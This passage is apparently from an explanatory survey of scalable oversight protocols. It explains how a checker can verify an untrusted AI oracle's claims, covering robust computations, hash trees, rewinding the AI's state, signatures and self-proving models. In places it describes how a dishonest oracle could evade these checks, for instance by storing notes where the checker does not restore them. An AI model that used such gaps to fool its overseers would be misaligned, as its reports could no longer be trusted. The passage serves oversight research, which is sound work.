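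Chen and colleagues therefore look at computations that do not depend on any single answer. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. The definition also allows changed answers to alter later questions that depend on them. They argue that robustness is a natural condition when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could reverse would not mean much.

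Let ε be 1 per cent, and suppose that the computation uses a million judgments. Any list of answers that leads to a false result must contain more than 10,000 wrong ones. The simplest of their protocols for this case has three steps:

1. The oracle runs the computation, records every question and answer in a list, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. It proves, by Kilian's method, that the computation would ask those questions and reach the claimed result if it received those answers.
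3. The checker picks 2/ε places in the list at random, which here means 200. The oracle reveals them, and the checker puts the same questions to the black box.

If the result is false, each place has more than a 1 per cent chance of exposing a wrong answer. The checker misses them all with probability at most

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134.

It can reduce this by asking about more places:

| Judgments the checker asks for | Chance of missing every wrong answer |
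|---|---|
| 200 | 13.4% |
| 1,375 | 1 in a million |
| 6,897 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

These numbers would be the same for a computation with a billion judgments. But only the hash tree stops the oracle from changing the list after it learns which places the checker picked, so the overall guarantee is computational.

Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that work even if a dishonest oracle has unlimited computing power. Both use a kind of interactive proof in which the checker reads only a few entries of a long list and need only reject lists that are far from every acceptable one. But the checker can get the entries only from the oracle, which could make them up as the checker asks for them.

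If all the questions in the computation are fixed in advance, the oracle can prove separately that the questions it reveals are the right ones, and the checker can confirm the answers with the black box. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the oracle first sends a *checksum* for each stage of the computation. A checksum is a shorter string computed from the list, and any two different lists close to the correct one have different checksums. This commits the oracle to one list without any assumption about hash functions.

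The stronger guarantee requires more work from the checker. Apart from questions to the black box, the checker's running time grows with the number of wrong judgments the computation tolerates (10,000 in the example) multiplied by the circuit's depth.

### A black box with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' last protocol drops the robustness requirement and instead assumes that the black box computes a low-degree polynomial. The checker then needs to query the black box only once.

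For example, let the black box square numbers modulo 101, and suppose that a computation asks it about 3 and then 5. The oracle describes the questions by the polynomial G(X) = 3 + 2X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. The answers should follow the square of G,

9 + 12X + 4X²,

which gives 9 and 25. An oracle that wants to pass off 26 as the second answer might commit to 9 + 13X + 4X² instead. The checker then picks a random X, say 10. G(10) is 23, and the black box answers that the square of 23 leaves remainder 24. The oracle's polynomial gives 34, so the checker rejects.

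As in sum-check, if the field is large enough, two different polynomials have a negligible chance of agreeing at X. The oracle must commit to both polynomials before it learns X, and the security of this commitment depends on an unproven assumption about a lattice problem.

| Setting | Questions to the black box | Liars it holds against |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | in proportion to b/ε, for an error of 2⁻ᵇ | all |
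| ε-robust, questions in d dependent stages | roughly in proportion to b × d/ε, for an error of 2⁻ᵇ | all |
| ε-robust, hash-tree protocol | 2/ε, for an error below 1/2 | those with limited computing power |
| low-degree black box | 1 | those with limited computing power |

The number 23 was not one of the questions in the computation, and a human judge has no answer for points like it, so this protocol suits databases better than people. Anyone can extend a database's entries to a low-degree polynomial, but the checker then needs a trusted source for the polynomial's values.

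Robustness is also a demanding requirement. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the work on debate, a contract that a single comma can ruin. A contract is sound only if every passage is, so one wrong judgment about one passage changes the result. They suggest asking several people about each passage and taking the majority view. If 15 people judge each of 10,000 passages, changing 8 of the 15 judgments on one passage is enough to reverse its verdict. The computation therefore tolerates at most 7 wrong answers out of 150,000, or about 0.005 per cent, and the checker would need around 43,000 judgments instead of 200. For a task like this, an opponent who knows where the bad passage is and has a reason to point it out is much more useful than a random sample.

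### Restoring an AI to an earlier state

A person who runs an AI system can save its state, ask a question, then restore the state and ask another question, which the AI answers with no memory of the first. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) build a protocol on this. Once the AI has settled on its list of answers, the checker saves its state and restores that state before each request to see an entry in the list. No reply can depend on the other requests, which has the same effect as making the AI write the list down.

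The checker needs no hash function, and the guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power. The computation must be robust, and the number of questions to the black box is proportional to 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the checker does not restore.

Guan and colleagues give another reason to avoid cryptographic assumptions. AI systems have recently produced results that are still under review. If the results are correct, they would refute a standard conjecture about how long satisfiability takes to solve and lead to a faster attack on a widely used form of encryption.

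The protocol's accompanying experiment uses handwritten digits. The black box is a small classifier that classifies an image from six of its pixels and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation runs it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether a majority of its guesses match a given digit. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to 67 million, the checker needed a median of 74 to 80 questions for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

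The computation could tolerate about 30 per cent of the answers being wrong, which is why so few questions were enough. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the same method would need about 2,800 questions. Guan and colleagues also chose only images on which the vote was correct and the margin was wide enough. The checker ran faster than the direct computation only from about seven million guesses onwards, though it would do so much sooner if each guess took more computation than a table look-up. The AI's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as the computation itself.

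Having the black box sign its answers also avoids the impossibility. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that every computation, robust or not, can then be checked efficiently. The oracle claims that there is a list of correctly signed answers that leads to the stated result. An ordinary program can test such a list, so Kilian's kind of proof applies, and an oracle would have to forge a signature to prove a false result. The checker has to trust whoever signs, whether a doctor, a laboratory or a secure chip, and the guarantee is computational.

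Chiesa and colleagues also prove that without signatures some of these claims have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the checker is allowed to work longer than the computation takes. They compare this to a company that wants to prove that a secret molecule passes laboratory tests. To confirm a result, a checker has to submit the molecule, and so learns its structure.

### AI systems that supply certificates

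An AI can learn to provide certificates for claims that have them. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training *self-proving models*, which prove their answers to a fixed checker. Soundness holds for every input and against every model, but completeness holds only on average, meaning the model should succeed on most inputs of the kind it trained on.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,147 and 899 is 31. It can prove this with the numbers 11 and −14, because

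1,147 × 11 − 899 × 14 = 31.

Any number that divides both 1,147 and 899 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 31. Since 31 divides both numbers, it is the greatest that does. No wrong answer has such a proof, so the checker can be certain.

A small language model trained only to give the answer was right almost every time, but its users could not tell which answers were wrong. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model proved its answer for about 60 per cent of inputs. Further training with feedback from the checker raised this to about 78 per cent, and training on proofs that included the intermediate steps reached about 96 per cent. The checker could not verify the remaining answers, though they may well be correct.

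A formal proof written in Lean is a certificate, so readers need not trust the AI that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, readers have to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

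Publishing whole manuscripts also gives up the protection that Christiano's filter was meant to provide. Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but the model still determines which valid proof appears and all the text around it. A filter that released only one bit would withhold the ideas that mathematicians want to read proofs for.

### Questions without an exact statement

All these methods need a claim that is either true or false. "This plan is good for humanity" is not yet such a claim, so a soundness error has no meaning for it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* identifies this as the main obstacle to its proposal. It suggests that an IP-Oracle might help prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, for instance by designing molecular machines, but leaves open whether anyone could specify such machines mathematically.

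A black box makes it possible to replace the vague question with an exact one, such as whether most members of a panel would approve the plan after reading certain arguments. An honest oracle can then correctly prove that the panel would approve the plan, even if the plan has a danger that the panel would overlook.

Even this requires the checker to know what the computation is, including which questions go to the panel and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people cannot describe the task at all, which may include much of the work they most want an AI's help with. If people describe only part of a task, the proof covers only that part. For example, an AI could prove that a design for a molecular machine meets every requirement on a list, and the machine might still do harm in a way that nobody thought to rule out.
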